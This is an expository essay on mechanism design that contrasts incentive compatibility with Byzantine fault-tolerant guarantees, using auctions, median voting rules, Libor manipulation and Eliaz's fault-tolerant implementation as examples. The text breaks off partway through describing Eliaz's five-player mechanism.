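# Incentive Compatibility and Adversarial Robustness in a Single Mechanism

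## Mechanisms, equilibrium and adversaries

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory concerned with writing rules for auctions, elections, contracts, cost sharing and, more recently, computer networks whose members belong to different owners. Most economic analysis predicts the outcomes of existing institutions, whereas a mechanism designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for an institution that would produce it. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, therefore calls the field the "engineering" side of economic theory.

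A designer may want to guarantee that self-interested participants will keep following the rules because they benefit from doing so. She may also want to guarantee that the result will stay acceptable when some participants behave arbitrarily, through error or malice. Economists developed the theory of the first guarantee and computer scientists the theory of the second, largely separately and with different methods of proof. A mechanism that provides one guarantee may fail to provide the other.

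### Rules, private information and goals

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions or reports into an outcome, often with payments. In an auction, the reports are bids, and the outcome is a winner and a price. Economists call a participant's private information, such as the most a bidder would pay, her type. A strategy specifies what a participant will do for each type she might have. The designer's goal is expressed as a choice rule, which lists the acceptable outcomes for each combination of participants' preferences. An example of a choice rule is "Sell the painting to whoever values it most."

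A designer who knew everyone's preferences could order the right outcome. Maskin illustrates the difficulty of not knowing them with an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. In the first of two possible states of the world, Alice's order from best to worst is gas, oil, coal, nuclear, and Bob's is nuclear, oil, coal, gas. In the second, both care more about the future, and Alice's order is nuclear, gas, coal, oil, while Bob's is oil, gas, coal, nuclear. The authority wants a fuel that each ranks first or second, so its choice rule selects oil in the first state and gas in the second.

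Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. Suppose the authority asks each of them to report the state, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if their reports differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports the second state. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports the first. The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

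### Incentive compatibility

A mechanism is incentive compatible if following the rules, or reporting truthfully, is each participant's best choice under a stated assumption about the other participants.

Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), his definition requires truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a player whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

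Suppose Ana values the object at 10, Ben at 8 and Cleo at 5. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays 8 and gains 2. Any other bid above 8 would win her the object at the same price, and a bid below 8 would lose it. Ben could win only by bidding above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to him, a loss of 2. Cleo would also have to pay 10 to win, and would lose 5.

This shows only that honesty is best when the others are honest. To show that it is a dominant strategy, let the others bid anything, and write *B* for the highest of their bids. If Ana wins, she pays *B* whatever she bid, so her bid determines only whether she wins. She wants to win when *B* is below 10 and lose when it is above 10, and bidding exactly 10, her true value, achieves both. If Ben bids 12 by mistake, he wins an object that Ana values more, but 10 is still her best bid because she would have to pay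 12 if she outbid him. The same argument works for Ben and Cleo with their own values in place of 10. If the winner paid her own bid instead, Ana would want to bid just over 8, and she would have to guess Ben's bid.

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the dominant-strategy condition as an inequality:

uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

F maps reports to outcomes, and uᵢ is participant i's payoff. The inequality must hold for every participant i, every true type θᵢ, every false report θᵢ′, and every combination θ₋ᵢ of the others' reports.

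An ex post equilibrium is less demanding because each player's strategy must be best, whatever the others' private information, only when the others follow their strategies. This condition matters when one player's information affects another's value. Suppose two oil companies compete for a tract, each has taken a survey reading, and the tract is worth to each company twice its own reading plus its rival's. The company that reports the higher reading wins and pays three times the other's report. A company that wins against an honest rival makes a profit of twice its own reading minus twice the rival's. This is positive exactly when its own reading is higher, so honesty is best at every pair of readings. With readings of 5 and 1, the first company pays 3 for a tract worth 11. But if the rival whose reading is 1 reports 4, the honest company pays 12 for the same tract and would have done better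 to lose.

The dominant-strategy and ex post conditions coincide when each player's value depends only on her own information and players only report their types, because any false report by a rival is also one that an honest rival might have made.

Bayesian incentive compatibility rests on the most assumptions. It assumes that the other players report truthfully and that their types come from a probability distribution every player knows. Honesty only has to be a player's best strategy on average over that distribution, so the player may regret it in particular cases.

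Designers accept the weaker forms because the dominant-strategy form rules out so much. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that in quite general settings the only dominant-strategy mechanism is dictatorship, in which one person chosen in advance always gets her favourite outcome. Payments loosen this restriction, but they may not cover the cost of the project. For example, three residents value a bridge at 50, 40 and 30, and the bridge costs 100. Under the mechanism of Clarke and Groves, they build it if the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each resident then pays the cost minus the total the *others* reported. A resident's report affects whether the bridge is built but not the price she pays if it is, so honesty is dominant for the same reason as in the second-price auction. However, the residents pay only 30, 20 and 10, leaving 40 of the cost uncovered. D'Aspremont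 and Gérard-Varet balanced the budget in 1979 by using the weaker Bayesian form. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that even then, some people who know their own type would rather not take part.

### Good and bad equilibria

The ex post and Bayesian forms both build on Nash equilibrium. A profile of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her payoff by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. Maskin uses it to rescue the energy authority. Alice now chooses Top or Bottom, Bob chooses Left or Right at the same moment, and the authority reads the fuel off a table:

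| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In the first state, Left is dominant for Bob because he prefers oil to coal if Alice plays Top, and nuclear power to gas if she plays Bottom. Alice's best reply to Left is Top, so the outcome is oil. In the second state, Bottom is dominant for Alice and Bob's best reply is Right, so the outcome is gas. Each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it yields the fuel the authority would have chosen had it known the state.

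It helps a great deal that there is only one. A mechanism partially implements a choice rule if, for each profile of preferences, at least one equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome. It fully implements the rule if its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the acceptable ones, so that no bad equilibrium remains. (Novikov also lists a version between the two, weak implementation, in which every equilibrium outcome is acceptable but some acceptable outcomes may never arise.)

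Partial implementation can be very easy. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes a mechanism for cases where all the participants know the state. Everyone reports the state, and the mechanism carries out an acceptable outcome if the reports agree and punishes everyone if they don't. Honesty is an equilibrium because a lone liar triggers the punishment, but any lie that all the participants tell together is also an equilibrium. In Carroll's example, a buyer and a seller want to trade a good at a price of 20 if its quality is low and 30 if it is high. The seller may worry that they will both report low quality every time. She cannot change this alone, since the sale is canceled if only she reports high quality.

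Even the second-price auction has bad Nash equilibria. If Cleo bids 20 while Ana and Ben bid nothing, Cleo gets the object for free, and neither rival gains by outbidding her, since the winner would then pay 20. Ana probably wouldn't settle for this, because bidding 10 can never hurt her and might help. Dominant strategies give players a reason to pick the honest equilibrium without guessing what others will do, a reason they lack in Carroll's reporting scheme.

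For institutions that run for years, it seems more natural to read an equilibrium as a stable pattern of recurring behaviour than as the conclusion that clever players reach by reasoning about one another, which is how game theorists sometimes treat it. Drivers keep to the right because they have met thousands of other drivers who did. Few of them calculate anything, and none would gain by switching sides alone. Keeping to the left would be just as stable. On this reading, a player's evidence that the others will follow their strategies is that they have been doing so, and calling the pattern an equilibrium means that no player would gain by departing from it alone.

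Nash equilibrium guarantees only stability, and a stable outcome may be a poor one, as Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011) point out in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. They add that people may not want what the designer assumes. For example, a user of a file-sharing network might sabotage it for fun. A user might also run the software incorrectly.

### Machines that may do anything

Computer scientists first studied misbehaving participants in the form of faulty hardware. In the 1970s NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, which would make their safety depend on their computers. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a computer designed for such aircraft. Several processors carry out each task independently, and any processor that needs the result takes a majority vote, usually two out of three.

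The permitted failure rate was too low for any test to measure, so the engineers had to prove reliability mathematically. Such a proof normally starts from a list of the ways parts fail, but modern circuits failed in ways too subtle to list, so the SIFT team distinguished only between units that had failed and units that had not. Since nobody could put a probability on the more unusual failures, the procedure for synchronising the processors' clocks had to withstand the worst possible behaviour, "even though that behavior may seem unrealistically malicious".

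Clock synchronization shows why this was necessary. The traditional method uses three clocks, each of which resets itself to the median of the three readings. Suppose clock A runs a little ahead of clock B, and clock C is faulty. If C's degraded signal registers at A as slightly ahead of A, and at B as slightly behind B, each healthy clock's own reading is the median, so neither is corrected. A and B then drift apart, although only one clock has failed.

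Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that tolerating *t* faulty processors takes at least 3*t* + 1 processors in all when the faulty ones can send inconsistent information to the others. Engineers had assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, but a fault of this kind can defeat any traditional three-processor method. Such faults are called Byzantine after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which retold the problem as a story about an army with traitors among its generals.

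In the story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Whatever the traitors do, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. This is impossible with three generals, one of them a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have received "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell these cases apart, so Lieutenant 1 must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants obey different orders.

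Adding a fourth general lets the loyal generals agree despite one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order to the other two, then acts on the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, compare the same three messages and reach the same decision. For larger armies, Lamport and colleagues proved that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, unless messages carry unforgeable signatures, which make the problem solvable for any number of traitors.

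The model has *n* machines. Up to *t* of them, called faulty or Byzantine, may behave arbitrarily, while the rest run their programs as written. A stated property must hold in every case. The model includes no payoffs or beliefs, and the designer does not need to know whether a fault comes from malice or a hardware defect.

The designer does have to assume that every other machine obeys. This was reasonable for an aircraft computer. In the SIFT project, one organisation, the research institute SRI, was responsible for the software on all the processors, and a processor has no interests that could lead it to disobey. Economists could not assume obedience, because their participants are taxpayers, bidders and firms, who hold information that the designer lacks and have their own uses for it. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no mechanism could provide public goods efficiently, because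 each person would pretend to care less about them than she did. Assuming obedience would have ignored this problem, so economists assumed instead that participants pursue their own interests, and that the designer broadly knows what kind of interests these are. That assumption does not cover faulty components such as a broken clock, which have no interests.

People do sometimes obey anyway. Abraham and colleagues note that most users of the file-sharing program BitTorrent keep uploading after they have the files they wanted, which is arguably against their interest. But obedience became a much worse assumption once the machines in a network had different owners. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen (2001) observed that protocol designers had always assumed computers follow instructions unless they are faulty or malicious, whereas a computer on the internet is more likely to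 do whatever benefits its owner. They proposed paying the owners. In their routing example, the owner of each link in a network reports what it costs to carry a message, the message takes the cheapest route, and each owner on that route receives the highest price they could have reported without losing the traffic. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, as in the second-price auction. But their model assumes every participant is self-interested and leaves out the faulty machines that older protocols were built to tolerate.

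## How an equilibrium claim differs from a worst-case guarantee

In Nisan and Ronen's model, all link owners pursue profit, while in Lamport and colleagues' model, all loyal generals obey orders. When written in the same notation, the two theories differ in who may break the rules, what everyone else does meanwhile, and what the claim protects.

Write s for the strategies the designer recommends, sᵢ for player i's part and s₋ᵢ for everyone else's. In a Nash equilibrium, for every player i and every alternative action bᵢ,

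uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

The equilibrium inequality compares a player's payoff from following s with their payoff from deviating, assuming everyone else follows s. It doesn't include the other players' payoffs, so s can be an equilibrium even if some deviation would hurt the deviating player slightly and everyone else severely.

A worst-case guarantee against t faulty players has a different form. For every group M of at most t players, and every combination of actions aₘ that the group might take,

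F(s₋ₘ, aₘ) ∈ f(θ)

F still maps actions to an outcome, and f(θ) is the set of outcomes the choice rule accepts when the players' true preferences are θ. Several players, the set M, may now deviate from s together. The guarantee is that the outcome stays in f(θ) as long as the players outside M follow s.

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, strengthened the first claim so that it survives faulty players. In his version, for every player i, every alternative bᵢ, every group M of at most k other players and every aₘ,

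uᵢ(sᵢ; aₘ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ; aₘ)

On both sides, the faulty group plays aₘ and the remaining players follow s. When k = 0, this is Nash equilibrium. When k = n − 1, everyone else may do anything, so sᵢ must be a dominant strategy. For values of k in between, a player has to trust that enough of the others will follow the rules, but she doesn't need to guess which of them won't or what they will do instead. This property is called incentive robustness, and the guarantee about F is called outcome robustness. Neither implies the other.

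### An auction with a faulty bidder

Eliaz points out that the second-price auction has the first property without the second. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo again value the object at 10, 8 and 5, but Cleo bids 100. She wins, pays Ana's bid of 10 and loses 5. Honest bids were still the others' best choice, as when Ben bid 12 by mistake, because either of them would have had to pay 100 to win.

But the designer wanted to sell the object to the person who values it most, and it has gone to the person who values it least. Ana's gain has fallen from 2 to 0. Because she played her dominant strategy, she cannot regret her own bid, but she can still lose a lot because of someone else's.

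Economists sometimes describe dominant strategies in terms that hide this difference. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) write that strategy-proofness (dominant-strategy incentive compatibility) guarantees the designer that the decision depends on people's true types in the way she intended. That follows only if every participant acts on the incentive. Eliaz therefore requires a mechanism to have both the equilibrium property and the worst-case guarantee. Whether such a mechanism exists for a given choice rule depends largely on a condition he calls k-monotonicity.

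### Four ways to choose a number

Suppose five flatmates must agree on a monthly payment into a shared fund. Their ideal amounts are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Each flatmate reports an ideal, and a rule turns the five reports into one amount. Suppose also that one report may be false in any way, and that the result is acceptable if it lies within the range of the other four flatmates' ideals.

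Under the median rule, honest reports give a result of 30. If the person at 50 reports 10,000, the result is still 30. The person at 40 would like a higher result, but any report above 30 doesn't change it, and a report below 30 can only lower it. The same reasoning applies to everyone on either side of the median, whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. The honest result is again 30, and it stays at 30 when the person at 50 reports 10,000. A false report that isn't dropped must lie between two honest ones, so the average stays within the range of the honest reports. But the person at 40 can gain by reporting 50. The rule then drops the 10 and one of the 50s and averages 20, 30 and 50 to get 33.3.

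The plain mean has neither property. The report of 10,000 raises it from 30 to 2,020, and the person at 40 can raise it to 40 by reporting 90.

A rule that sets the payment to the highest report gives the remaining combination. Only the person at 50 can lower the payment by lying, and she already has what she wants. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, yet a single report of 10,000 raises the payment to 10,000. This rule is the counterpart of the auction that Cleo spoiled.

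| | One false report cannot push the result out of range | One false report can |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty is always best** | Median: stays at 30 | Highest report: rises to 10,000 |
| **A lie can pay** | Trimmed mean: stays at 30, but the person at 40 can get 33.3 | Plain mean: rises to 2,020, and the person at 40 can get 40 |

The two rules in the top row belong to the same family. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that when preferences are single-peaked, every efficient strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike takes the median of their reports and some fixed ballots added by the designer, which Jennings and colleagues call phantom votes. With five voters and four phantoms at the top of the scale, the median of the nine ballots is the highest real report. The theory of incentives therefore allows both the safest rule in the table and one of the most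 fragile, so a designer who wants the safe one needs some other reason to choose it.

A worst-case guarantee also depends on how much slack the choice rule allows. If the person whose ideal is 10 reports 10,000, the median moves from 30 to 40. That is within the others' range, but a designer who required the exact median of the true ideals would count it as a failure. Slack would not have helped much in the auction, because even the goal of selling to either of the top two bidders fails when Cleo wins.

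Some definitions tie the slack to how far the honest participants disagree. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses one for machine learning in which many parties train a model together and combine their updates. For any reports, and any subset of n − f parties who might be the honest ones, the squared distance between the result and the subset's average must be at most a fixed multiple κ of the subset's spread, which is the average squared distance of its reports from their average. In the flatmates' case, when the person at 50 reports 10,000, the honest reports average 25 and their spread is 125. The median's squared distance from 25 is 25, a fifth of the spread. The mean's squared distance is nearly 32,000 times the spread, and it grows without limit as the false report grows.

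The trimmed mean's weakness had practical consequences for Libor, for decades the main benchmark for short-term interest rates. Each day a panel of large banks reported the rate at which they could borrow, and the calculating agent dropped roughly the top and bottom quarter and averaged the rest. In *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) show that a single bank could move this average, contrary to a common belief that it could not because an extreme report would drop out. Their example uses the seven reports for the three-month Australian-dollar rate on 29 June 2012. If the lowest bank had copied the highest, its report would still have dropped out, but from the top of the list instead of the bottom. The second-lowest report, 3.99%, would then have dropped out at the bottom, and the highest, 4.03%, would have entered the average, raising the benchmark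 by 0.8 basis points (0.008 percentage points).

They calculate that, on average over 2005 to 2012, one bank could have moved the Australian rate by 1.13 basis points, the US-dollar rate by 0.45, and the 43-bank euro rate by 0.17. The US-dollar rate had 18 banks at the end of the period. Three banks acting together could have moved the Australian rate by 3.47 basis points. These figures measure the opportunity for manipulation. The reports alone could not show which banks had used it, because honest reports varied so much from day to day.

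### The median in more than one dimension

The median has two natural extensions to decisions with several dimensions, but neither fully preserves both of its properties.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) picture every voter pulling the result towards her report with equal force until the pulls cancel. No minority can drag the result arbitrarily far, even by colluding, but a voter can sometimes bring it closer to what she wants by exaggerating. Suppose three people are choosing a meeting place. One lives so far to the east that her pull is always due east, one lives a kilometre north of the town hall, and one a kilometre south. Three equal pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart, which puts the meeting place 0.58 km east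 of the hall and 1.15 km from the southern resident's home. If the southern resident claims to live two kilometres south of the hall, the meeting place moves to 1 km from her real home.

Her gain in this example is modest, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed factor limits it in general. They also prove that the possible gain is limited in large groups whose reports come independently from one smooth distribution. The limit is low when opinion spreads evenly in all directions and high when people disagree mostly along a single line. The best lies tend to exaggerate along that same line, so strategic voters would make the reports look more polarised, which would strengthen the incentive to lie.

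The other extension takes the median of each coordinate separately. When an odd number of people choose a point on a plane and care only about their straight-line distance from it, every strategy-proof rule (one that makes honesty a dominant strategy) that treats people alike and never picks a point when another would be better for some and worse for none is a coordinate-wise median for some choice of axes. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) cites a proof of this and shows that, with n people, total travel under the coordinate-wise median can reach √2·√(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times the minimum. That is 12% above the minimum for three people and approaches 41% for a large group. No other deterministic strategy-proof rule that treats people alike has a better worst case.

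The coordinate-wise median also keeps some outcome robustness, because each coordinate stays within the honest range as long as faulty reports are a minority. The coordinates may still make no sense in combination. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe three people dividing a budget among three projects, each of whom wants to spend all of it on a different one. Each project gets two votes for nothing and one for the whole budget, so the coordinate-wise median spends nothing, even though nobody is faulty. The geometric median gives each project a third. Under the coordinate-wise median, groups can also gain by lying together, though no individual can gain by lying alone.

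All this assumes that people care only about distance. Zhou (1991) showed in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* that if the designer must allow for every continuous and convex preference, any strategy-proof mechanism for a decision with more than one dimension must be a dictatorship.

### When one fault removes the reason to cooperate

Cleo's bid of 100 spoiled the outcome of the auction but left Ana with the same reason to bid honestly. Abraham and colleagues describe a bargaining game in which a single departure spoils the outcome and also removes the other players' reason to stay. Each of n players either stays to bargain or goes home. If all stay, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays when someone else leaves gets 0.

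Everyone staying is an equilibrium. Since 2 is the highest payoff in the game, no group of any size could do better by leaving. But if one player leaves out of confusion, anger or for some other reason, each of the others' payoffs falls from 2 to 0, and they would have done better to leave too.

The fear of such a departure may be enough. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will stay with probability p, independently. Staying is then worth 2pⁿ⁻¹ to her on average, while going home is worth 1 for certain, so she should stay only if pⁿ⁻¹ is at least one half. With ten players, each of the others must be about 93% likely to stay, and with a hundred players, about 99.3%. The equilibrium becomes more fragile as the group grows, even though the payoffs stay the same.

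The game also has a worse equilibrium, in which everyone goes home and gets 1. Unlike the better one, it is robust, because a player who stays behind by mistake hurts only herself, and going home remains the best choice as long as at least one other player can be relied on to leave.

### Is an attacker just a player with unusual preferences?

Game theorists can reply that an attacker is just another player with her own preferences. Somebody who bids 100 for an object worth 5 to her must want something else, perhaps to annoy Ana. Incentive compatibility makes following the rules the best choice for every player, whatever her preferences, so on this view it already covers attackers and a separate theory of faults is unnecessary.

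The first step of this argument is harmless but achieves little, because any action can be made to look like the best choice by assuming a preference for taking it. Eliaz suggests that a faulty player could be someone who makes mistakes, someone who wants to wreck the mechanism, or a member of a minority whose preferences the majority does not know. Only the first is hard to describe in terms of preferences, since a bidder who typed 100 instead of 10 would correct the bid if she could.

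Each proof of incentive compatibility covers a stated set of preferences, so it is a mistake to assume that the property holds for every player. The proof for the second-price auction assumes that bidders care about the value of the object to them minus the price they pay. The proof for the median rule assumes that people want the result close to their own ideal. Attackers often have preferences outside the set that the proof covers.

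Some players have stakes outside the mechanism. Eliaz's example is an Israeli election for prime minister between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon. With two candidates, voting for the one you prefer is a dominant strategy. Eliaz writes that Israeli Arab voters clearly preferred Barak but wanted even more to punish him for mistreating them, so they stayed at home, which in effect helped Sharon. The ballot gave them no way to express a wish to punish him. Someone can also create an outside stake deliberately by offering a bribe.

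The Libor banks had outside stakes as well. More than $300 trillion of financial contracts depended on the rate, and the banks that reported it held large positions in such contracts (Hou and Skeie, *LIBOR*, 2014). Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that a one-basis-point change in Libor or its euro equivalent could gain or lose it €68 million (Eisl and colleagues). Banks also wanted to look healthy during the financial crisis, and investigators found that Barclays managers had given an instruction to keep the bank's reports low to protect its reputation. Four banks paid more than $3.5 billion in settlements.

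Replacing the trimmed mean with a median would not have solved this. Under a median, a bank's dominant strategy is to report its *ideal* result truthfully, but the administrators wanted to know its borrowing cost. A bank that profits from a higher rate has an ideal far above its borrowing cost. If its true cost is below the median, it can raise the median by reporting a figure above it. Eisl and colleagues estimate that a median would have reduced the effect of manipulation by about a third. The New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data* describes the dollar benchmark that has since replaced Libor as a volume-weighted median of actual transactions. To move that benchmark, a bank has to trade at the wrong price, which costs more than giving a false answer to a survey.

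Spite is a simpler case because it needs no stake outside the auction. Suppose Ben would enjoy seeing Ana pay more. If he expects her to bid 10, he can bid 9.90 instead of his true value of 8. He still loses, and Ana's gain falls from 2 to 0.10. But if she bids only 9, he wins and pays 9 for something worth 8 to him. Even slight spite makes his best bid depend on what he thinks she will do, so he no longer has a dominant strategy and the standard proof fails.

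A designer might respond by putting all possible preferences on the list. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any strategy-proof rule with at least three possible outcomes must then be a dictatorship. The median avoids this result because it only has to work for people with single-peaked preferences. Zhou's theorem shows that in several dimensions, dictatorship is unavoidable even when the list leaves out many possible preferences.

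Suppose she appoints a dictator. Honesty is then the best policy for everyone, but a dictator who wants to ruin the others will honestly ask for their ruin. Likewise, if the highest report wins, a flatmate who sincerely wants a payment of 10,000 will ask for it and get it. The argument from unusual preferences fails in these cases because someone who follows the rules can still do damage. Incentive compatibility gives a malicious person a reason to reveal what she wants, but it does not limit how much of it she gets. The median does set a limit, but only because one report among five carries so little weight, which we establish by counting reports, as in a proof about faulty machines.

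Defining a good outcome is also difficult if malice is a preference like any other, because the designer must decide how far the choice rule should satisfy it. Worst-case guarantees usually avoid this question by evaluating outcomes only from the non-faulty participants' point of view.

The argument does hold for attackers with ordinary motives. The auction is designed for bidders who want the object at a low price, and such a bidder gains nothing by lying. Other attackers require an additional defence. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) adds one to a mechanism that samples the preferences of people in a network. Its strategy-proof versions work for rational people, and an audit committee drawn from the sample defends against those who misreport out of malice. Keeping malicious participants completely in check requires large samples, and the analysis assumes that nobody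 colludes.

### Can a fault threshold cover selfishness?

The reverse argument seems stronger at first. A faulty player may do anything, including whatever a selfish player would do, so a system that tolerates t faulty players must also tolerate t selfish ones, and there is no need to study their incentives.

This is correct, but many more than t participants may deviate selfishly. Engineers can keep a fault threshold low when breakdowns are roughly independent. If each of a hundred machines has a 5% chance of failing, more than a third of them will practically never fail together. Selfish deviations are not independent, because if breaking a rule benefits one participant, it probably benefits every participant in the same position, and it can benefit all of them at the same time.

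File-sharing networks provided some early evidence that self-interest can lead many users not to contribute. What a user can download depends on what other people share, while sharing her own files uses her bandwidth and may get her sued. Abraham and colleagues cite measurements of Gnutella, one of the first such networks, in which almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Agreement protocols typically tolerate faults in less than a third or less than half of the machines. If almost 70% of users had abandoned such a protocol, its guarantees would no longer have applied.

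Gnutella kept working because a file-sharing network can function as long as somebody has the file. The measurements are therefore evidence of how many people free-ride when they can, not of a fault threshold failing in practice. They also fit poorly with the economist's assumption, since a model of purely self-interested users predicts that nobody would share, and about 30% did.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on secure machine learning, which usually assumes that a majority of users are honest. They argue that activists, companies and politicians all want to bias the results of content moderation or recommendation, and that it is more realistic to assume every user does. A guarantee that requires an honest majority would not apply in that case.

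### Persistent faults and single betrayals

How often someone breaks the rules is a separate matter from why they do it, so the distinction between equilibrium and adversaries is not the same as the one between a system's steady running and sudden attacks on it. The two distinctions are related, since people see the usual pattern of behaviour every day, whereas a sudden attack may have no precedent.

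Faults can last for years. The faulty clock in the SIFT example gives misleading signals at every reading. In systems where users pay one another for services in virtual money, Abraham and colleagues expect some users to hoard far more of it than they could use, and others to work for nothing. Neither group fits the standard account of self-interest, but both can be permanent features of the system, so a designer can study and plan for them. Cleo's bid of 100, however, may be a one-time slip.

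Self-interested behaviour can also be either persistent or sudden. Free riding on Gnutella and false reports to Libor went on day after day. A company treasurer, by contrast, may be honest for twenty years because her salary is worth more than anything she could quietly steal, then take the pension fund and disappear once she has sole control of it. Her preferences may be the same as before, and the larger opportunity can explain the theft without her having become irrational or malicious.

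The Nash inequality must hold for every alternative action, so it covers even a theft that the treasurer could commit only once. In practice, however, people often see a system running smoothly and infer that it is in equilibrium. Twenty years of honest accounts are good evidence that petty theft does not pay her, but much weaker evidence about stealing the pension fund, because she had never before had the chance to take it.

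## Implementing a choice rule when some players are faulty

Eliaz wanted a mechanism with both incentive robustness and outcome robustness. A majority vote can have the first without the second. Suppose the five members of a village hall committee can pay for a new roof or a new kitchen, but not both. Ana, Ben and Cleo prefer the roof, Dan and Eva prefer the kitchen, and the choice rule selects whatever most members prefer. With two options, voting for the one you prefer is a dominant strategy. But if Cleo ticks the wrong box, the kitchen wins by three votes to two, even though three members prefer the roof.

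If the other members knew what Cleo wanted, they could have told the designer. Eliaz's mechanism uses this kind of knowledge. Every participant reports the whole group's preferences, so the result need not depend on any one person's report. However, Dan and Eva want the designer to believe that Cleo prefers the kitchen, so the mechanism must also give them a reason to tell the truth.

### Equilibrium with up to k faults

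In Eliaz's model, the players know one another's preferences, but the designer does not. The designer and the non-faulty players know that at most k of the n players are faulty, but not which ones, exactly how many, or what they will do. A faulty player has ordinary preferences, which still count towards the choice rule, but she fails to act on them.

A strategy profile is a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the incentive robustness inequality, which means that each player's strategy remains a best response whatever any k of the other players do, as long as the rest follow the profile. The condition gets stricter as k rises, so an equilibrium that tolerates two faults also tolerates one. With n players, the condition is ordinary Nash equilibrium at k = 0 and requires every player's strategy to be dominant at k = n − 1.

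Many Nash equilibria fail this test. In the energy authority's game, Alice plays Top and Bob plays Left in the first state, which gives them oil. If Bob plays Right by mistake, they get coal, and Alice would rather have played Bottom and got gas. Coal is also unacceptable, since neither of them ranks it first or second.

To state what a mechanism must achieve, write Eₖ(θ) for its set of k-fault-tolerant equilibria when the players' preferences are θ. The mechanism implements the choice rule f if, for every θ,

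F(Eₖ(θ)) = f(θ)

and every equilibrium in Eₖ(θ) also has outcome robustness against up to k faulty players. The equation is full implementation, as it applies when nobody errs.

### Why one witness is not enough

Suppose a choice rule accepts option x under one set of preferences but not under another. Maskin showed that a mechanism can implement the rule in Nash equilibrium only if some player who likes x at least as much as some option y under the first set prefers y under the second. Economists call this condition monotonicity. Without it, the actions that led to x under the first set would still be an equilibrium under the second.

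When one player may be faulty, a mechanism cannot safely let a single player's objection change the result. Eliaz's k-monotonicity therefore requires at least k + 1 players who used to like x at least as much as y, and at least one of them must now prefer y. In his example with three players and three options, the rule that accepts any option some player ranks first is monotonic but not 1-monotonic.

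| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old preferences** | a, b, c | b, a, c | b, a, c | a and b |
| **New preferences** | b, a, c | b, a, c | b, a, c | b |

The rule drops a because player 1 now prefers b to a. That preference change is enough for monotonicity, but not for 1-monotonicity, which also requires that one of the other two players liked a at least as much as b under the old preferences. Both of them already preferred b.

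The committee's majority rule is 1-monotonic. A winning option always has at least three supporters, and it can stop winning only if one of them changes sides.

Eliaz's theorem also requires no-veto-power, which means that the rule accepts any option that at least n − 1 players rank first, perhaps tied with others. He proves that a mechanism exists for every k-monotonic rule with no-veto-power if there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. The faulty players plus one other player must therefore make up less than half the group, so tolerating one faulty player takes at least five players, and tolerating two takes at least seven.

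### The mechanism for five players and one fault

Each committee member submits a list of everybody's preferences, an option and a whole number. Three rules turn the five submissions into a result.

If at least four members submit the same list and the same option, and the choice rule accepts that option for that list, that option wins. One faulty member therefore can't stop the roof from winning when everyone else submits the true list and names the roof.

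If exactly three members agree in this way, their option still wins unless the other two make a valid objection. The two objectors must submit the same list and option as each other, and according to the *majority's* list, both must like the majority's option at least as much as the one they propose. This rule prevents the members from settling on a false list. It requires two objectors because one might be faulty.

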